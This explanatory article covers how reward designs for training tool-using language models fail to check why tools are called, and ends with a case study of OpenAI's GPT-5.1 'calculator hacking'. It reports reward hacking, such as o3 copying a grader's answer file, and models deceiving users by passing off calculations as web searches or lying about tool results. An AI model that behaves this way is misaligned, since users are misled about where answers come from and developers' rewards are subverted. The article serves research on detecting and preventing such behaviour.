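# How AI models learn to misuse tools when nothing checks why a tool was called

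## Tool calls, and what training and tests usually check

A tool call is a structured request from an AI model for outside software to do something, such as search the web, calculate or run code, and return the result. On its own, a language model only produces text, has no information beyond its training data, and can make mistakes in exact arithmetic, so developers connect it to search engines, browsers, calculators, code interpreters and company databases. They also train it to use these tools, usually by scoring its attempts at practice tasks. The scores mostly depend on whether the final answer is right and the output has the correct form. Few depend on why the model called a tool or whether it used the result. A model can therefore learn to make tool calls that only appear to contribute to its answers, and still get full marks.

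### How a model calls a tool

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". The model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its input. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then continues writing.

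OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for GPT models, divides the exchange into five steps. The developer's application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools. The model replies with a call. The application runs the tool, then sends back the result, and the model either answers or makes another call. For a question about the weather in Paris, a model might call a tool named get_weather with the location "Paris", receive a temperature of 25 degrees and put that into a sentence.

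Many models also write out some reasoning before each call, so a longer task becomes a loop of reasoning, call and result that ends in an answer. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes it as y = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T), where each a is an action by the model, each o is the observation a tool returned, and the last action gives the final answer. Trajectories can get long. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) allowed a search agent they trained at Amazon up to 100 tool calls per question.

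The log of a single call is much shorter. In the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The result carries the same identifier, the content that the tool returned ("15 degrees", say) and, if something went wrong, an error flag. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for much the same things. Its description field describes the tool ("Multiply two numbers") and stays the same from call to call. No field holds the reason for a particular call. By default, a system records which tool ran and whether it failed, but not the arguments or the result, which are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information.

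### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a score called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model how to do the task well at this stage, so it can learn what the developer wants only from the reward.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. It is simple to build and easy to scale, as *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but it ignores the steps in between. A format reward is a score for well-formed output, such as valid tags and tool calls, whatever their content. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding an accuracy reward and a format reward together with equal weight, for problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Developers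 of tool-using models took over the same pairing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give the usual formula for agents that do research by searching:

R = λ·R_format + (1−λ)·R_answer

R_format checks that the tags and tool calls are valid, R_answer checks that the final answer is correct, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. Nothing else affects R, so two trajectories with valid formatting and correct answers get the same R for any λ, even if one model read its search results closely and the other ignored them.

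Many developers add various checks on the calls themselves. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) awards a tenth of its format reward for making at least one valid tool call, and adds a separate reward that grows with the number of calls until it levels off at six. *Agent World Model* (2026) ends an attempt at the first malformed call, with a reward of −1. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares each call with a reference call, giving 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names match, and a final 0.3 if their values match too. This tests whether the model picked a tool that the reference's writer considered suitable, but the score doesn't depend on what the model later does with the result. *MUA-RL* (2025) doesn't check the calls themselves and gives 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, on the grounds that a model then can't earn reward from call syntax alone.

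Chang and colleagues gave their search agent a positive reward only if it made at least two successful tool calls and a language-model judge gave credit to the final answer. An earlier version also gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required box, but they removed it after the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using tools. They acknowledge that the two-call rule checks that the calls ran, but not that the answer depends on what they returned. A model that has memorised an answer can still make two incidental searches and collect the reward. Because the reward does not exclude such cases, the researchers look for them by reading trajectories.

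The boxed guesses are a small example of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way that defeats what the score was meant to measure. The term does not imply malice, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts under-investment in qualities that nobody measures as one form of it. A run can both reward hack and reach the correct answer, so Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, scores correctness and exploitation separately. One of the benchmark's tasks is to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found the grader's file of precomputed identifiers and copied them. The benchmark marked the run as both correct and an exploit.

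Tests of finished models have similar gaps. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing benchmarks into three levels, by whether they test making correct calls, completing a task, or coping in an interactive environment such as a website or a desktop. Most tests of calls check their structure and the choice of tool. Two, When2Call and WTU-Eval, check whether the model should have called a tool at all. Tests at the higher levels usually measure task success. None of the survey's categories covers whether the answer depended on what the tool returned, or whether the model described its tool use truthfully. The survey mentions agents that misrepresent their tool usage, but as a risk for future work.

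### One question, four trajectories

Suppose a user who is planning a long hotel stay asks an assistant what 23 nights at 148 euros cost. The answer is 3,404 euros. The assistant has a calculator and a browser, and the developer provided the browser for looking things up on the web. Here are four things it might do:

- Mental sum: the model multiplies 23 by 148 in its own reasoning, makes no call and answers 3,404.
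- Calculator run: the model sends 23 × 148 to the calculator, gets 3,404 and reports it as a calculation.
- Browser run: the model types 23 × 148 into the browser's search box, gets 3,404 and tells the user that it has looked up the cost of the stay.
- Price search: the model looks up the hotel's current rate, finds that it is 148 euros, multiplies by 23 and reports both the rate and the total.

The browser run is a simplified version of a real case called calculator hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* as a new form of reward hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

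All four trajectories are well formed and end in 3,404, so each earns the full reward under the usual formula. In the training method that Chang and colleagues used, the model learns from the differences between attempts at the same question, so four equal rewards would not push it towards any of the four trajectories. A log on default settings would not help much either. It leaves out details including the search text, so the browser run and the price search would both appear as one successful browser call.

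They are plainly not equally good, though, and it takes five properties to say why.

A tool call is needed if the model would fail to answer adequately without it. Current models can multiply 23 by 148 themselves, so the calculator run probably fails this test. The price search is harder to judge because it depends on what the user wants. The search is unnecessary if they only want the supplied price multiplied, but the model has no other way to find out what the stay would cost today. Anthropic's guidance is similar. It treats the need for current prices as a reason to use a tool, but not a question the model can answer from training.

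Fit is whether the model used the tool for its intended kind of job. A calculator is for sums and this browser is for finding things on the web, so the browser run fails on fit even though it returned the right number.

Dependence is whether the reasoning or the answer would change if the tool had returned something else. If the hotel's page had shown 160 euros, the answer should have been 3,680. If the model would have answered 3,404 anyway, its answer didn't depend on the price search. Ma and colleagues base their definition of tool-call hacking on this property. Dependence is also the hardest of the five properties to check from a log, because a single trajectory shows only what happened with the result the tool returned.

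Truthful report means that what the model tells the user about its tool use matches what it did. The browser run fails this check most clearly, because the model did a sum but said it had looked something up. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues count deceiving the user about tool use as one of the 20 separate kinds of misbehaviour they track in ChatGPT conversations.

A tool call is permitted if the user's request and the rules of the operator (whoever deploys the assistant) allow it. OpenAI lets developers restrict a model to a list of allowed tools. The list covers tools, not individual calls, so a rule that permits the price search also permits the browser run.

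If the operator has enabled both tools, the four trajectories come out as follows.

| Trajectory | Need | Fit | Dependence | Truthful report | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental sum | no call | no call | no call | yes | no call |
| Calculator run | no | yes | yes, if the model takes its answer from the result | yes | yes |
| Browser run | no | no | yes, if the model takes its answer from the result | no | yes |
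| Price search | only if the user wants today's price | yes | yes, if the total follows the rate | yes | yes |

The browser run can pass a test that checks only whether the model's answer depends on the tool's result, because a model that copies whatever number the browser returns is using that result.

To check all five, an evaluator needs provenance, which is a record of where each part of an answer came from, including which call produced it, why the call was made, and what it returned. For the price search, the record would show that the 23 came from the user, the 148 from a browser call made to find the current rate, and the 3,404 from the model's own multiplication. For the browser run, it would show that the 3,404 came from a browser call made to do the arithmetic, which contradicts what the model told the user. Ma and colleagues built part of such a record. Their system gives every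 retrieved passage an identifier, and after each tool result the model must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the relevant passages. This ties each step to a source, although the model supplies the citations itself and could cite a passage it never used. The purpose of a call is harder to record, because an evaluator has to take it from the model's written reasoning or infer it from the call.

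Some failures on these properties matter little. An unnecessary calculator call wastes a little time and money. So does an idle call, which contributes nothing to the answer. For example, a model might work out 3,404 and then run a search that it ignores. The browser run does more damage, even though its number is right, because the user thinks a website has confirmed the cost of the stay and so has a reason not to check it. If the hotel now charges 160 euros a night, the user will be 276 euros short.

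The claim is that a model learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, and that properties nobody checks can vary, though they won't necessarily go wrong. Chang and colleagues discarded roughly a quarter of their training questions because the model could answer them with its tools switched off. After training on hard questions from the remainder, their agent improved on all three search benchmarks they used, with a search engine that wasn't used in training. They take this as a sign that it had become better at searching in general. Questions like those are hard to answer correctly without using the tool, so checking the answer also partly checks whether the model depended on the tool, whereas checking the answer to the hotel sum doesn't test this at all.

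## Why a reward for correct answers leaves tool use unchecked

A reward that depends only on the answer leaves a model free to make pointless tool calls, but it doesn't teach the model to make them. Training works by comparing attempts, so pointless calls become more common only if attempts that contain them score higher on average than attempts that don't. Even a bonus of a tenth of a point for calling a tool can create that difference.

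### How GRPO assigns credit

Many developers train tool-using models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts and a checker scores them. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

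A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Each update makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A separate term, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this training began. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same question.

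An older method, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point, so it can give different parts of the attempt different amounts of credit. GRPO has no critic, which saves a lot of memory because a critic is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But standard GRPO gives every token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step) the same advantage as the whole attempt.

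*CriticSearch* (2025) shows how this works for search agents. The training update covers everything the model wrote (its reasoning, search queries and final answer) but not the text the search engine returned. If the model worked out the right answer and also ran a search whose results it ignored, the search query gets as much credit as the reasoning. *CriticSearch* proposes a critic that reviews the attempt afterwards to assign credit more finely.

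The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. That one error hardly changes the final reward. Cursor deals with such mistakes by inserting a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to behave without the hint as it would have with it. This method requires locating the mistake first, and an unnecessary search produces no error message to locate it by, because it looks like any other successful search.

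### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, four with an idle tool call and four with no call. The idle calls contribute nothing, so each group gets three of its four answers right.

With an outcome reward alone, the group's average reward is 0.75, and each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Three of the four idle calls are in correct attempts, so they get a positive advantage even though they didn't contribute to the answer. The fourth is in a wrong attempt, and its negative advantage is three times as large, so the four sum to zero. The advantages of the attempts without a call also sum to zero.

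Now suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for any tool call. The attempts with an idle call now average 0.85, the others still average 0.75, and the group's average is 0.80. Attempts with an idle call therefore average 0.05 above the group, and attempts without a call average 0.05 below it.

| Attempts | Number | Reward without bonus | Advantage without bonus | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
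|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle call, right answer | 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 1.1 | +0.69 |
| Idle call, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| No call, right answer | 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.46 |
| No call, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.84 |

After dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantage of an idle call is about +0.11, which is small compared with the effect of luck. If all four attempts with an idle call had happened to be right, and only two of the other attempts, the idle calls would have averaged +0.58 even without the bonus. But luck raises the advantage of idle calls on some questions and lowers it on others, so its effect roughly cancels out over many questions, while the bonus raises it every time.

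The effect is much larger on questions where all eight attempts are right. Normally the model learns nothing from such a group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all or none of the attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty has any effect. With the bonus, four attempts score 1.1 and four score 1. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, almost nine times the effect in the mixed group. Making the bonus smaller barely helps, because dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up. A bonus of 0.01 also gives advantages of +1 and −1.

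A tool bonus in GRPO encourages tool use most strongly on questions where the model's attempts all get the same result. These include questions it can already answer without the tool, as well as questions it always gets wrong. A developer might welcome the bonus on the questions it always gets wrong, since trying the tool may be the only way to find an answer.

### When an idle call pays

The same reasoning works for any bonus or cost. Let g be the amount by which a call raises the chance of a correct answer, b the bonus for calling, and c the cost of the call, all measured so that a correct answer is worth 1. On average, a call pays when

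g + b > c

An idle call has a g of zero, so it pays whenever the bonus exceeds the cost.

A tool call often lowers the expected reward only slightly. Some developers do penalise poor tool use. Liu and colleagues mention OTC-PO, which penalises inefficient calling, and AutoTIR, which includes tool misuse in its reward. In other systems, a call lowers the expected reward mainly because it might go wrong. *Agent World Model* ends an attempt with a reward of −1 if a call is malformed. If one call in a hundred is malformed, and the attempt would otherwise have earned 1, each call lowers the expected reward by about 0.02. In MATCH, the method from Liu and colleagues, calls beyond those in the reference answer are neither rewarded nor penalised.

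A bonus for tool use can be less obvious than 0.1 added to the reward. Under Chang and colleagues' two-call rule, for example, a model that has memorised an answer earns nothing for it unless it also makes two successful calls. On such a question, the rule amounts to a bonus as large as the reward for a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues argue that existing training mostly rewards models for calling tools rather than using them. This is right if the required format includes a call or the developer adds a bonus for calling. It isn't quite right for the usual reward, which combines format and answer, because an attempt with valid tags and no call can score as well as one with a call.

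Their own method includes something close to a bonus for calling tools. One part of its reward checks the model's statements about whether each tool result was helpful. A valid, consistent statement scores +1, an invalid one scores −1, and an attempt that never calls a tool scores 0. A model could therefore run an unnecessary search, truthfully say the result was unhelpful, cite nothing and score +1. Other parts of the reward test whether the evidence affected the model's judgement and supports its answer, and these may outweigh that advantage.

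A bug in the reward can also favour the wrong calls. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in earlier designs that added up separate points for the tool's name, the names of its arguments and their values. Suppose the reference call for the hotel sum sends "23 × 148" to the calculator, and the model sends the same input to the browser. With the weights that Liu and colleagues use, adding the points would give the browser call 0.6 out of 1 even though the tool is wrong. MATCH gives it 0. Cursor had a different bug. It discarded attempts with broken calls, so the model could avoid a low score by breaking a call.

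Calls can also save effort, which makes c negative. If a developer penalises long reasoning or limits the length of an attempt, sending a sum to a browser may take less effort than working through it. The browser may also be more accurate than the model, in which case g is positive. The browser run from the hotel example then raises the model's expected reward without any bonus. The inequality doesn't include fit or truthful report, so the reward is the same whether the model tells the user that it did a sum or that it looked up a price.

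### Penalties and false alarms

A developer could try to remove the incentive by penalising idle calls. If a detector catches an idle call with probability d, and the penalty is F, the call stops paying when

d·F + c > b

With a bonus of 0.1 and a deduction of 0.02, the penalty for idle calls must exceed 0.16 if a detector catches half of them. If it catches only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 1.6, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

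Large penalties are risky because detectors make mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags a proper call with probability f, that call pays only when

g + b > c + f·F

Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, each call lowers the reward by 0.02, and the developer has already removed the bonus. The search has a net gain of 0.03, while an idle call loses 0.02. If the developer then adds a penalty of 0.5 and the detector wrongly flags one proper call in ten, the expected penalty on the search is 0.05. This is more than the search's net gain, so training now pushes the model to stop searching and answer from memory. In this case the penalty only does harm, because idle calls already reduced the reward once the bonus was removed.

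Keeping the bonus gives the developer more room for error in setting the penalty. The penalty must be more than (b − c)/d to deter idle calls and less than (g + b − c)/f to avoid deterring useful ones. If the detector catches half of the idle calls and wrongly flags a tenth of the useful ones, any penalty between 0.16 and 1.3 works. In this simple model, some penalty will work as long as the detector flags idle calls more often than useful ones, but the developer needs a reasonable estimate of both rates to find it.

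The way a developer trains the detector can also cause false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded each investigation on its own, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but the auditors still needed practice on models without hidden behaviours, which made up half of the training in the best version. These auditors weren't looking for idle calls, but a detector of idle calls would face the same problem if its training examples included few proper calls.

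A penalty also creates an incentive to avoid detection. A model can reduce d·F by making fewer idle calls, or by making the same calls and adding a sentence that appears to use the result. Training rewards both unless the detector can distinguish them.

### Paying for only part of the job

Economists have studied a version of this problem in how employers pay workers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a school can measure test scores much more easily than curiosity or creative thinking. If the tasks compete for the teacher's effort, higher pay for test scores draws effort away from everything else. If the teacher cares only about total effort and the school can't measure one of the tasks at all, any bonus for the measured task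 leads the teacher to put all their effort into it. A fixed salary can then work better than performance pay, provided that the teacher would do some of both tasks without a bonus.

A reward for correct answers doesn't measure how carefully a model uses what its tools return. Careful use competes with answering correctly if reading results closely takes tokens that the model needs for something else or that the developer penalizes. But careful use can also help the model answer correctly, and then the reward encourages both. This happens on questions that a model can't answer without its tools, like the ones Chang and colleagues selected.

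Holmström and Milgrom's worker dislikes effort and chooses how to use it, whereas a model in training has no such dislike, and only the reward or the limits on the attempt can make a long search a disadvantage. Their remedy, a fixed salary, doesn't work for the model either. The equivalent would be giving every attempt the same reward, which in GRPO sets every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing. Their warning about adding a strong incentive for whichever part of a job is easy to count, such as the number of calls, still applies.

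*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an imperfect reward is safe to optimise. It compares a true reward, which captures what the developer wants, with a proxy that the developer can compute. The paper defines the proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

An outcome reward fails this test easily. Say that the true reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.1 for each idle call. One model is right 75% of the time and makes no idle calls, so its true reward averages 0.75. Another is right 76% of the time and makes one idle call per question, which gives it 0.66. The outcome reward ranks the second model higher. (If both were right 75% of the time, the outcome reward would rank them equally, and the pair would not show that the proxy is hackable.)

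Skalse and colleagues proved that if a model can choose among its actions with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only in trivial cases, where the proxy or the true reward is constant or the two rank all behaviour identically. Leaving terms out of the reward, as an outcome reward does, usually doesn't make it safe from hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their theorem for models with only a finite set of possible behaviours, which guarantees that under a mild condition some useful unhackable proxy exists. But language models choose tokens with probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so the first theorem seems closer to their case.

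This standard is demanding, because a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more forgiving standard in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a reasonable proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under some reference model. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and makes no idle calls, while the trained model is right 90% of the time and makes one idle call per question. If each idle call lowers the true reward by 0.1, the true reward has still risen from 0.5 to 0.8, so this definition doesn't count the result as reward hacking. If each idle call comes with a false claim to have checked something, and the developer counts the two together as a loss of 0.5, the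 true reward has fallen to 0.4. Whether the proxy counts as hackable therefore depends on how bad the misuse is, which can't be determined mathematically.

Both definitions describe what could happen if training pushed far enough in the wrong direction, not what will happen to a particular model.

### Habits that carry over

Idle calls can spread even with no bonus and no bug, if a model picks up the habit on questions where the tool helps.

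Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer and loses 0.02 of reward for each tool call. The tool raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 90% on some of the training questions and makes no difference on the rest. Always calling the tool earns more than never calling it if the tool helps on more than 4% of the questions, because 4% of the 0.5 gain is 0.02. Calling it only when it helps would earn more still, but only by 0.02 for each question where the model skips the call. That small difference is the model's only incentive to learn when the tool helps, and it disappears if there is no penalty for calls.

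The choice of training questions can also remove the pressure to avoid unnecessary tool calls. Liu and colleagues update their model only on examples that require a tool call, so this stage of training never rewards it for answering directly.

How far a habit spreads depends on how strongly learning on one kind of task affects behaviour on others. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified mathematical model, explores this for a different habit called reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that. In the simulations, a habit that leads to higher reward on one task also becomes more common on similar tasks. Reward-seeking can win out over the skills for each separate task because it works better from the start, or because the model gets better at it faster. Under the post's assumptions, more varied training makes this more likely, even if reward-seeking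 was rare to begin with. The post acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into reward-seeking or not, and assuming that getting better at a task one way doesn't help the model do it the other way.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more developed theory in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they report that it held up across several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

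Calling a tool whenever one is available also works across many environments, so the same logic may apply to it. That logic would apply to good habits too, such as reading search results carefully. Current training is varied, with about a million environments for agents according to Lambert (2026) in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more on what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from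 before and after this kind of training, but didn't find the effect. Because the results differ, theory alone can't predict how such training affects tool calls.

It also can't predict how often models make idle calls, because that would require values for the gain, bonus and cost on real training questions, and for how strongly habits carry over between them. The frequency also depends on how the AI model behaves at the start of training. In the standard equation for how traits spread under selection, which the model in *Physics of RL* resembles, a habit that appears in one attempt in a thousand initially spreads about 250 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, includes such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the effects of a model's starting point. A model that never makes an idle call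 in training can't learn the habit from a bonus, however large. Finding out how many models do make idle calls requires records of their behavior.

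## A deployed case: models that used the browser as a calculator

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT. The version that reasons before it answers sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. This happened in conversations with ordinary users, not in a test designed to provoke it. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in those conversations.

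### What OpenAI has disclosed

Williams and colleagues define the behaviour in a single line, and OpenAI's blog post about the same research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), has a similar line. The researchers published overall rates but no conversations, so there is no example of what a user asked, what the model typed into the browser or what it wrote afterwards. The model may have told users outright that it had searched, or only given that impression.

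The behaviour can fit the definition even when the answer is right. As with the hotel sum, the user can get the right number but the wrong idea of where it came from, which is why OpenAI counts the behaviour as deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, lists it among the deceptive behaviours the company had found in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also counts it as reward hacking, which implies that the model learned the habit in training, where something similar had scored well. A model receives no reward while it talks to users. The paper and the blog post don't describe that earlier score. Williams and colleagues don't say whether the reward included a bonus for using the browser, whether a grader mistook calculations for searches, or whether anyone traced the cause. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI describes training only in general terms, as reinforcement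 learning that teaches models to think before they answer. The classification may well be right, but these documents don't contain enough detail to check it.

### A label that names a motive

In the same card, OpenAI labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Unlike the name "calculator hacking", this label includes a motive. ChatGPT normally cites the web pages it draws on, but a calculation has no page to cite. The label suggests that the model did calculations to avoid finding and citing sources, which a real search would have required.

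This would explain why the model calculated instead of searching, but not why it used the browser to do so. A model can avoid citations just as well by doing the sum in its own reasoning, so the browser call presumably had some other advantage. The browser may have been more accurate than the model or saved it effort, the reward may have included a bonus for using the browser, or a grader may have given credit for apparent research. Each explanation would call for a different fix, and these documents contain no evidence favoring any one of them.

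The model's supposed motive, to avoid citing anything, is also uncertain. OpenAI gives no example of it in the card. The definition that Williams and colleagues published three months later leaves it out, and they describe their categories only as slightly refined versions of earlier ones. The label also refers to a calculator tool, while the paper refers to a browser used as a calculator. The model may have stated the motive in its reasoning, and OpenAI's graders could have seen it there, because they read the reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened, if it did.

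### How deployment simulation works

Many safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Such tests reveal only the problems that the prompts happen to cover, and they don't show how often a problem will occur in normal use. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested, instead replays real conversations with a model that OpenAI hasn't released yet. It has five steps:

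1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up that resembles ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers aren't tracking yet.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list and fix a grading prompt for each item. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses these prompts to label the replies. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 for some misbehaviour, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
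5. After the release, the researchers apply the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The researchers tried simulating several in early experiments, but the estimates didn't get noticeably better.

The third step is the most useful for finding a behaviour like calculator hacking. To write a conventional test for it, a developer would first have had to imagine that a model might present a calculation as a search. A simulation can reveal the behaviour without that foresight, as long as the model receives the kinds of request that lead to it and the audit detects it.

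Simulated conversations are also hard to tell from real ones. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, which makes the results misleading. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the attempts in each set of conventional tests.

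### Catching it in retrospect

OpenAI tested this method on calculator hacking only after it released GPT-5.1. The researchers had GPT-5.1 reply to conversations that users had held with GPT-5, and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. In one passage of the blog post, OpenAI writes that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but a later passage has the more accurate "would have".

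The result shows that the method can find a behaviour that was new with the model under test, since GPT-5.1 wrote the replies and only the opening messages came from the older conversations. But it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and common behaviours are the easiest to find. Williams and colleagues also already knew what a successful audit would find. They call the result "limited positive evidence" about how sensitive the audit is.

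A better test would be whether the simulation could catch a new kind of misbehaviour before anyone had seen it in real use. The researchers couldn't test this with GPT-5.4 because they found no new kinds of misbehaviour when they audited real conversations with it.

### How often it happened

Calculator hacking was most common in GPT-5.1. OpenAI states that this was the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, but plots the rate on a chart without giving the number in the text. The chart also covers GPT-5.4, whose most common misaligned behaviour, presenting made-up facts as true, occurred in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking therefore probably occurred in more than about one in 310 of GPT-5.1's replies.

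The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If the estimate for GPT-5.1 is right, the rate had fallen at least 29-fold. The documents don't explain what changed. By GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the rate had risen to 35.2. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues report for calculator hacking and three related categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
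|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result and attributing it to a tool. In calculator hacking, the model gets a real result but misrepresents how it did so. Lying about tools was about six times as common as calculator hacking in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and both behaviours roughly tripled from the first model to the second. The rate of false claims to have finished a task hardly changed, so the increase wasn't part of a general rise in dishonesty about work.

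With GPT-5.4, calculator hacking still occurred in only about one reply in 2,800, and lying about tools in about one in 480. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise in calculator hacking, because the samples contained roughly 22 cases from GPT-5.2 and 250 from GPT-5.4. But other things changed besides the model. Rates for many behaviours also moved from week to week while the same model was in use, often by more than between one model and the next. OpenAI updates the instructions that ChatGPT gives its models during these periods, and Williams and colleagues name this as one reason such changes are hard to interpret.

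The rates are also hard to interpret because they count all replies, including those in which the model never opened the browser. If GPT-5.4 used the browser in one reply out of 20, for example, 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies would mean that about one browser-using reply in 140 involved calculator hacking. The paper doesn't give the actual share of replies that used the browser, so the tripling could mean that GPT-5.4 was more likely to pass off sums as searches when it used the browser, or just that it used the browser more often.

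### Why the forecast was wrong

The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 21 times as high, the largest error in the GPT-5.4 study. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11.0 per 100,000, which is also too low but much closer.

For lying about tools, the same method forecast a rate of 198.2, which was within 5% of the real rate. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. The simulation improved on that assumption more for this category than for any other. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. In the main statistical test, which the researchers had registered in advance, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming no change.

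A forecast could have been wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated ChatGPT differed from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap between simulated and real behaviour must then come mostly from the simulation. Imperfect simulation was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

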